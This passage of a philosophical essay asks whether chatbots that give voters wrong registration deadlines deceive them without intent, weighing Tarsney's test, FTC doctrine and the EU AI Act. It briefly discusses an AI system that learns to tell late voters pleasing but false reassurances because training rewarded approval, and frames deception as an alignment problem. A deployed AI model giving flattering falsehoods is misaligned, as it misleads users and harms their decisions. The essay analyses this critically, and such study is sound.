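The two wrongs also differ in that disparate impact is a comparison between groups, which limits the analogy. One rejected applicant cannot show disparate impact just by pointing to his own result, but on the broad notion a single voter with one false belief can have been deceived. A chatbot that regularly misleads a certain kind of user, such as people who have missed the deadline, would be a closer counterpart to disparate impact, while Steffi's remark about Lewis would have no counterpart.

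The Office of Legal Counsel also argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to base decisions on race to avoid claims. Whether or not this is true of employers, a similar worry applies to AI. A company held responsible for every false belief its chatbot caused might make the chatbot refuse to discuss voting. This would prevent some errors but also deprive other voters of a correct answer. On the other hand, Kalpana Kotagal, an EEOC commissioner who opposed the agency's change of policy, pointed to the growing use of AI tools with "inherent biases" in employment decisions. A standard based only on intent is least useful where software makes the decision and no person thought about the result.

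### Being deceived and being mistaken

Simon acknowledges the main objection to her proposal, that it "muddies conceptual waters" between being deceived and making a mistake. If a voter wrongly believes that the deadline is 13 October, it seems important to know whether someone deceived her or she made a mistake herself.

The broad notion partly preserves this distinction. A voter who believes a chatbot's invented date has been deceived in the broad sense, because the answer caused her error, but one who misremembers a date she once read correctly has made a mistake without being deceived in any sense. As with the dictionary definition, the hardest case is E, where the error is partly the voter's own.

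A broad notion does more damage to the distinction between deceiving someone and being wrong oneself. The operator in case B believed the old date, just as the voter did. Saying that he deceived her groups him with the operator in case A, who wanted her to miss the deadline. The remedies also differ, since case B requires someone to update a database, while in case A a correction will not help until someone stops the operator.

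Some recent work on AI mixes the two notions. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, a 2026 workshop paper by Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, counts humanlike design as deception when it claims agency or selfhood, whether the designer's use of it is "intentional or unintentional". But the paper also defines deception as "a deliberate act" to make someone believe what is known to be untrue. A designer who gives a chatbot a friendly voice without thinking about its effects meets the first description but not the second.

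Babel and colleagues' framework has four levels. The second, "transparent deception", covers a humanlike robot that keeps telling people it is only a machine. If users believe it, they may have no false belief about the robot, so the case may not be deception even in the broad sense. Babel and colleagues want designers to think about when humanlike features are justified, but they could ask that without calling all humanlike design deception.

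Simon replies to the objection that the ethical advantages of a broad notion outweigh the loss of clarity. She describes the broad notion as "a conceptual choice", so she does not need to show that it is the ordinary meaning of the word or the only correct one. This is a reasonable way to choose a technical term, and Birch defends his definition for biology similarly. But the broad notion must then serve its purpose better than the alternatives. One alternative is the term "misleading", which does not make the operators in cases A and B sound alike.

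### Blame without intent

The argument from responsibility also seems to conflict with Simon's view that intent matters for blame. When she discusses the analogy with discrimination, she asks whether developers can deserve blame for harm they did not intend, even though intent is the usual basis for blame.

The danger is an argument of this kind:

1. The company's chatbot caused a false belief, so the company deceived the voter.
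2. Deceiving people is wrong, and those who do it deserve blame.
3. So the company deserves blame.

The first step is plausible if "deceive" is used in the broad sense, and the second is plausible if it is used in the narrow sense, at least where the deceiver has no good excuse. But the conclusion follows only if the word means the same in both steps. In the broad sense, the second step is false, because it implies that Steffi did wrong by telling Paul about a talk on Lewis. A company could fairly complain that its critics were using a word that suggests dishonesty without trying to prove that the company had been dishonest.

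Simon replies that those who have more power bear more responsibility for the consequences of what they do and of what they negligently fail to do. This bases blame on power instead of intent. The developer of a chatbot can test thousands of answers before release, decide which subjects it may discuss and study complaints from all its users. The voter sees one answer and usually has no way to examine how the model produced it. It is reasonable to expect more care from the developer than from the voter, or from Steffi.

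The reply removes the conflict, because a negligent company can deserve blame even if it meant no harm. But the blame then depends on negligence, not on how deception is defined. Suppose two companies' chatbots give the same wrong deadline, one through an innocent error and the other through negligence. Both companies deceived their users on the broad notion, and neither did on the narrow one. A philosopher who holds the narrow notion can still blame the negligent company as severely as Simon does, for carelessly misleading voters.

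Simon might answer that people are less likely to ask about negligence once someone has assured them that nobody was deceived. This is possible, but the interviews by Zhan and colleagues suggest that people can hold developers responsible without assuming any intent to deceive. However, everyone in that study had reported receiving "deceptive" responses, so they may already have been using the word in something like Simon's sense. The study does not show whether they would have been more forgiving if the researchers had asked about "mistaken" responses.

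Power is also an imperfect guide to negligence. A large developer may have taken every reasonable precaution, while a small county office that runs a chatbot on the developer's model has forgotten to update its own calendar. In that case, the office is at fault. Simon's principle is a more convincing reason to demand greater care from powerful companies than to blame them whenever something goes wrong.

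Sætra goes further than Simon, holding that some human is always responsible for what a robot does, even if nobody could have predicted it, because people chose to build an unpredictable machine. He compares the robot to a costume that its designer wears at a masquerade. This is too strict as a claim about blame, since it would leave no room for innocent error. It is more plausible if being responsible means having to put things right. A company that profits from a chatbot could be required to correct a false date, warn the users who received it and perhaps compensate them, without being accused of dishonesty or even carelessness.

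Simon's argument is strongest if we separate these two kinds of responsibility. A company may have to repair the effects of its chatbot's errors whether or not it was at fault, and it deserves blame if it took too little care. Neither judgment requires proof of intent, so her worry about hidden intentions is much weaker. In case C, for example, test records might show that the developer knew the model invented dates and released it for election questions anyway. A regulator with those records could hold the developer to account without first deciding whether to call the false date deception.

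## How a broad definition can avoid counting every error

If causing a false belief is enough for deception, almost every statement is deceptive, because almost every statement makes some hearer's beliefs about something less accurate. This is a stronger objection to the broad notion than the loss of clarity that Simon concedes. To avoid this problem, a broad notion needs a condition to replace intent. Tarsney has proposed one for AI, and American consumer law has applied others for decades.

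### Why effects alone are not enough

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells 1,000 users that the deadline for registering by post is 6 October. Nearly all of them learn the date, but 40 wrongly conclude that online registration closes the same day, 15 think the form has to arrive by then when a postmark is enough, and 5 wrongly assume that the election office will be open that day. If deception is defined only by its effects, this accurate answer has deceived 60 people. A longer answer would prevent some of these errors but also give people more to misunderstand.

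Simple fixes do not help much. If a definition required the hearer to be misled about everything, nothing would count as deception, since even a swindler's victim learns something true from him. Requiring the speaker to know about the false belief works fairly well for people, who foresee few of the misunderstandings they cause. But a very capable AI system might predict many of them, and it would then knowingly mislead a few users with almost every accurate answer. This requirement also wrongly excuses a speaker who avoids finding out whether what he says is true.

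These difficulties suggest that the ordinary notion of deception depends on motive. A physics teacher might tell her pupils that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun, knowing that this is wrong in several ways. She deceives them if she says it so that they will fail an exam and drop the subject, but not if she says it as a first step towards a better theory. The pupils may believe the same thing either way, so a definition based only on their beliefs cannot distinguish the two cases.

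This is good evidence about the ordinary notion, but it matters less to Simon, who offers the broad notion as a choice, not as a description of how people use the word. The cases may also differ in more than motive. A well-meaning teacher will correct the simplified picture next year, and her pupils would probably approve of the simplification if they knew about it. A definition can include such facts without mentioning motive.

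Counting every error as deception also creates a practical problem, because errors and strategies need different remedies. Tarsney treats hallucination as a problem of capabilities, which should shrink as systems improve. He treats deception as a problem of alignment, the fit between a system's aims and people's, and expects it to become more serious as systems improve, other things being equal. A developer who counted the two together could miss this difference. Suppose that after an upgrade, a chatbot's invented dates fall from 90 to 20 in every 10,000 answers, while its false reassurances to late voters rise from 10 to 40. The total falls from 100 to 60, but the false reassurances, which better models may not fix, have quadrupled.

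A definition based on function or on benefit to the sender would separate the reassurances from the inventions, but to apply it, an investigator has to know why the model gives each answer. Tarsney focuses on the hearer instead.

### Tarsney's test

Tarsney wants a definition that could support strict rules for AI, and he sets three requirements for it:

- It should cover more than false statements. A politician who says that "some people" may pay higher taxes, knowing that everyone will, has said nothing false.
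- It should not depend on attributing beliefs or intentions to an AI system, or on finding a person whose intentions can stand in for the system's.
- It should be subjective, meaning that it compares someone's beliefs with those she would herself accept under good conditions, and not with the truth or the evidence.

Tarsney uses a subjective standard to rule out paternalism. Suppose vaccines are safe, and a chatbot hides evidence of side effects so that a nervous user will believe they are safe. Under an objective standard, this would not be deception, because the chatbot has moved her towards the truth. Somebody would also have to decide which beliefs are justified, so on controversial questions AI systems would end up promoting the views of their developers or regulators.

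On Tarsney's definition, a statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move its addressee's beliefs about that question further away from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Two things make conditions semi-ideal:

- Someone has presented her with all the relevant information that is available to humanity, for example on the public internet.
- She has had enough time to think, given how difficult the question is.

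A person in these conditions may still reason badly or draw the wrong conclusion from a record in front of her. Tarsney keeps the standard this low so that researchers could place real people in roughly the same conditions and find out what they believe.

Suppose a voter's credence that a tax plan will cost her money is 0.3, and that it would be 0.6 under semi-ideal conditions. By this test, a statement is deceptive if it tends to lower her credence or raise it above 0.9, because either change leaves her further from 0.6 than when she started. A one-sided list of true facts could have this effect.

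For questions with more answers, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, one multiplies each semi-ideal credence by the natural logarithm of its ratio to the corresponding actual credence, then adds the results. In the invented example below, a user unsure of the postal deadline asks a chatbot, which tells her it is 13 October.

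| | 6 October | 13 October | Another date | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-ideal credences | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Before the answer | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| After the answer | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

The answer has moved her further from what she would believe if she looked into it properly, and it is deceptive if it tends to do this. The test also covers the voter whose credence that the date is 6 October falls from 0.9 to 0.4, whether or not she now believes it is some other date.

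To measure how misleading a system is, researchers would compare what people believe before using it, what they believe afterwards, and what they endorse after they have had the relevant information and time to consider it. They would have to repeat this for many people and questions. Tarsney considers such testing unrealistic at scale, because he thinks testing even one model would take thousands of hours of human work, and companies can cheaply produce modified versions of any model.

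Tarsney's alternative is to train "defensive" AI systems that automatically judge statements and add missing context. A defensive system that hallucinated would introduce new errors, so the plan depends on solving that problem first. He would also require AI-generated content to carry a record of the model, the prompt and the full original output. The prompt would show whether somebody had told the model to mislead, so evidence of intent would still be useful even though the definition does not mention intent.

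### Where the test gives the wrong answer

The words "tends to" partly answer the objection that everything is deception. If 40 out of 1,000 users draw a wrong conclusion about online registration, the answer arguably has no tendency to mislead people about it. But the definition sets no threshold for how many users must be misled, and it treats all questions as equally important. If most users wrongly assumed that the election office would be open on 6 October, the correct answer would be deceptive about its opening hours, even if hardly anyone cared about them.

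The test also fails when the public record is wrong. Suppose the election office's website shows 13 October by mistake, and the correct date appears only in an unpublished letter. Under semi-ideal conditions a user would believe 13 October, so by this test a chatbot that repeats the mistake does not deceive her. That seems fair, since nobody outside the office could have done better. But the test also implies that a chatbot deceives her if it gives her the true date, which is hard to accept.

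People who reason badly raise a similar difficulty. A man might go on believing that the moon landings were staged even after reading everything about them. A chatbot that persuades him they were real has moved him away from the belief he would endorse. Tarsney chooses not to assume that people deliberate well, so he seems committed to calling the chatbot's statements deceptive if they tend to have this effect on the man.

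Honest errors are the largest remaining problem. If Tarsney's test applied to people, Steffi's remark that there was no philosophy talk would be deceptive, because Paul would have believed the opposite if he had looked at the department's notices. Tarsney avoids this by proposing the test only for AI, which he wants to hold to stricter standards. He notes that AI systems can address millions of people individually, and that people understand one another's minds much better than a machine's. But a hallucinated date that users believe is still deceptive under his definition, even though he treats hallucination and deception as separate problems. He could reply that the definition identifies the statements people need protection from, while the distinction concerns how to prevent them.

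A condition about care, such as Evans and colleagues' standard of negligent falsehood, would excuse more errors. Evans and colleagues also suggest that users could guard against subtler deception by asking the system questions, such as whether a day's research would change their minds. Tarsney replies that people who receive marketing or political messages often have no chance to ask, and that a capable system could discourage the question or answer it misleadingly. These are good reasons not to rely on truthfulness alone, but a broad definition could still include a condition about care. It would count a statement as deceptive only if the statement leads people away from their semi-ideal beliefs and a careful system would have avoided it.

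### Deceit and negligence in private law

English law uses "deceit" in something close to the narrow sense. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), investors had relied on a prospectus saying that a tramway company had the right to use steam power, but the company still needed official consent, which it largely failed to get. The House of Lords held that fraud requires a false statement that the speaker knows to be false, does not believe, or makes recklessly, without caring whether it is true. The directors honestly believed the prospectus, so they did not commit deceit, even if they had been careless.

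The speaker must also have meant the other person to act on the statement. This makes deceit closer to D2 than to D1, so Michael could be liable for deceit if Gertrude relied on what he told her about the bridge and suffered a loss.

Careless speakers can be liable for a separate wrong, negligent misrepresentation. The person who relied on the statement generally has to show that the speaker owed her a duty of care, as a professional adviser might, and failed to take reasonable care. Steffi would owe Paul no such duty when she chats to him about Friday's talks. Courts can therefore order someone to pay damages for a careless falsehood without finding that he deceived anyone, and a defender of the narrow notion would want to describe the case the same way.

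### The Federal Trade Commission's test

American consumer law uses the word more broadly. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the agency that enforces it does not have to prove intent. In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, the FTC (1983) gives three elements:

- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
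- The consumer is someone acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The representation, omission or practice is material, which means that it is likely to affect her choice of a product or her conduct regarding it.

The first element requires only that a practice be likely to mislead. An advertisement can therefore be deceptive before anyone has believed it, even though deceiving someone means succeeding in misleading them. In this respect, the test is more about the advertisement itself than about what the advertiser has done to anyone.

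The misunderstanding must be reasonable, which excludes eccentric ones. The FTC quotes a 1963 decision about the few people who think all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. Bakers elsewhere may still use the name. But a practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", and if reasonable people could take a claim in two ways, the seller is liable for the false one. When a seller addresses a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond.

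Unlike Tarsney's test, materiality excludes false beliefs that do not affect what people do. Together, the two conditions exclude most of the 60 misunderstandings that the correct answer about 6 October caused. But they do not exclude honest mistakes. A seller who misreads a laboratory report and advertises the wrong result can meet all three elements.

Intent can still serve as evidence, though an investigator can prove deception without it. If a seller meant to convey a certain meaning, the FTC presumes that a reasonable consumer could understand the claim that way. If the seller knew, or should have known, that the claim was false, the FTC presumes that the claim was material.

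The FTC also treats advertising claims that lack a reasonable basis as deceptive. Most objective claims imply that the advertiser has some grounds for them, so if he has none, the consumer is under a false impression. In his reply about the bridge, Mahon similarly suggested that Michael deceives Gertrude about his own beliefs. By this reasoning, an unsupported claim could be deceptive even if it is true.

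### The FTC's proposal on AI

In July 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which an AI company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological aims. Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains that hallucinations alone do not raise this concern, because they result from technical limitations. According to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the proposal targets a deliberate decision to put another objective ahead of accuracy without telling users.

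The 1983 test can explain this apparent return to intent. In the FTC's view, AI companies have told consumers that their systems try to give the best answer possible within technical limits. A hallucination is consistent with that claim, but secret steering makes it false. The company's purpose matters here because the claim was about its purpose. If a company instead advertised that its chatbot's voting deadlines were always correct, an invented deadline would contradict the advertisement, whatever the company intended.

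The proposal lets a company pursue other objectives if it tells users about them clearly and conspicuously. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. The 1983 statement is similarly strict about fine print and routine disclaimers, so a standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would not necessarily protect a company that advertises the chatbot's accuracy.

The digital-rights group EFF (2026) opposes the proposal, arguing that it would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the arbiter of which AI outputs are accurate enough. Tarsney favors a subjective standard for much the same reason. He does not want officials or companies to settle contested questions for everyone else. The worry is more serious for one of the proposal's examples, a model trained to correct "historical injustices" in factual answers, than for a registration deadline that the state publishes.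 The consultation closed on 31 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026).

### "The objective, or the effect" in the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the distortion appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

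The word "purposefully" suggests that the article requires intent, while "the effect" suggests that it does not. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, favour the second reading. They list deceptive techniques as a separate type, so "purposefully" applies only to manipulative ones. Even a manipulative technique need only be designed, or "objectively" aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. Intent to distort behaviour is sufficient for the prohibition but not necessary. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the article the same way. The guidelines are not binding, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes, so a court could still disagree.

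The guidelines treat unintended falsehoods in two ways. A system may learn to deceive because this improves its performance in training, and the prohibition can then apply even if no human being wanted that result. But a generative system that "incidentally" presents false information may not be using deceptive techniques at all. The European Commission thinks this is most likely under three conditions:

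- The provider has properly informed users about the system's limitations.
- The provider has built in appropriate safeguards against false output.
- Nobody intends or uses the system for sensitive contexts where serious harm is likely, such as health, education or elections.

Functional accounts draw a similar line between learned techniques and incidental falsehoods, but they lack the standard of care that the conditions about warnings and safeguards add. A chatbot designed to answer voters' questions falls within one of the sensitive contexts, so its provider could not easily rely on the exception for hallucinations.

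The prohibition might still not apply to a wrong voting deadline, because it requires significant harm. The guidelines list the main types of harm as physical, psychological, financial and economic. Missing voter registration is none of these, though the guidelines acknowledge that broader harm to society may compound them. They also say the prohibition should be interpreted narrowly, because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

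The European test therefore excludes many errors without requiring intent. The authorities normally consider an average member of the affected group, as the FTC does, but they must also find that the practice threatens serious harm. When the penalty is this severe, it makes sense to require more than a false belief that changes what someone buys.

### Four wrong dates under two tests

The table shows verdicts only for cases B to E, because even the narrow notion covers case A. The verdicts assume that the correct date is publicly available and that a company advertises the chatbot to voters as a reliable source.

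| Case | Tarsney's test | FTC's 1983 test |
|---|---|---|
| B: outdated database | Deceptive | Probably deceptive, although everyone trusted the database |
| C: invented date | Deceptive | Probably deceptive, because the answer implies a basis that it lacks |
| D: learned reassurance | Deceptive | Probably deceptive, judged from a late voter's position |
| E: true date for online registration, misread | Deceptive only if the answer tends to mislead postal voters | Deceptive if a significant minority of reasonable users would misread it |

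The FTC's verdicts are only probable because a material claim must affect people's conduct regarding a product, and a registration deadline affects whether a voter posts a form. But the FTC has read this condition fairly broadly, and once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter. A chatbot's wrong answer is a similar failure in a product the consumer already uses. The company's claim that the chatbot is reliable would be easier to challenge, since it affects whether people use the chatbot. If a county office ran the chatbot as a free public service, the law might not apply, because it covers only practices in or affecting commerce.

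Tarsney's test has the same result in cases B, C and D, since the user would have found the right date by investigating. It therefore does not separate an error from a strategy. The FTC's 2026 proposal would separate them to some extent, because an invented date is an ordinary hallucination, and an outdated database also looks more like a technical failing than a decision to sacrifice accuracy.

Case D is harder to place under the proposal. The developers chose to reward answers that users liked. If they knew that this made answers to late voters less accurate and did not disclose it, they come close to what the proposal targets. If they never noticed, they made a design decision without choosing to give up accuracy, and the distinction between technical errors and deliberate choices does not settle the case.

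Case E shows the advantage of the FTC's conditions over the dictionary definition. Suppose that 30 out of 100 postal voters misread an answer that mentions online registration only in a footnote, and 2 out of 100 misread one that mentions it in the first sentence. The dictionary definition can't distinguish the two answers. Under the FTC's test, the answer with the footnote is probably still deceptive, since reasonable people often skip fine print. The two people who misread the other answer are more like the customers who expect Danish pastry to come from Denmark, so their mistake probably doesn't make that answer deceptive.

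Tarsney's test gives a less clear result for the second answer. If the other 98 voters' beliefs about the postal deadline don't change, the average belief moves slightly in the wrong direction. The definition includes no threshold for deciding whether this counts as a tendency to mislead.

### Other words for unintended falsehoods

The outdated database in case B is still deceptive under both tests, even if the company took every reasonable precaution. Someone who dislikes this result could add a requirement of negligence, or keep the tests and call what they cover something other than deception.

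"Misleading" is the obvious candidate, and it covers all four cases. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which the AI Act is meant to complement, already prohibits misleading commercial practices. According to the European Commission's guidelines, authorities need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that it has done so, and even accurate information can mislead because of how a trader presents it. But the word sounds mild, which may matter in case D, where false answers persist because they please the people they mislead.

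"Misinformation" usually means false content, whether or not anyone intends it to mislead, while "disinformation" is meant to mislead. "Misinformation" fits the wrong dates in cases B, C and D but not case E, where the chatbot's statement was true. A false date that nobody believes is still misinformation, because the term describes content rather than its effect on anyone. Skyrms also uses the word in a technical sense that concerns changes in probabilities, which could cause confusion.

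In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater borrow the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter, unlike a liar, does not care whether what he says is true. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, where the speaker tries to mislead people about what he is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for the truth. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because the model is designed to produce convincing text, not to convey facts. They prefer this description to "hallucination", which suggests that the model has misperceived something.

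| Word | Case B | Case C | Case D | Case E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misinformation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bullshit | No, if the operator tried to supply the right date | Yes | Yes, if training rewarded approval regardless of truth | No, if the chatbot relied on an accurate source |

"Bullshit" is a useful term because it points to a cause. If a model invents dates because nothing in its design ties its answers to the facts, correcting one date will not help much, whereas in case B it solves the problem. But the word applies equally to a correct answer the model produced in the same way. A chatbot that guesses 6 October has bullshitted as much as one that guesses 13 October, although the first chatbot's user will register in time. The word is therefore better for criticising how a chatbot works than for counting the voters it has misled.
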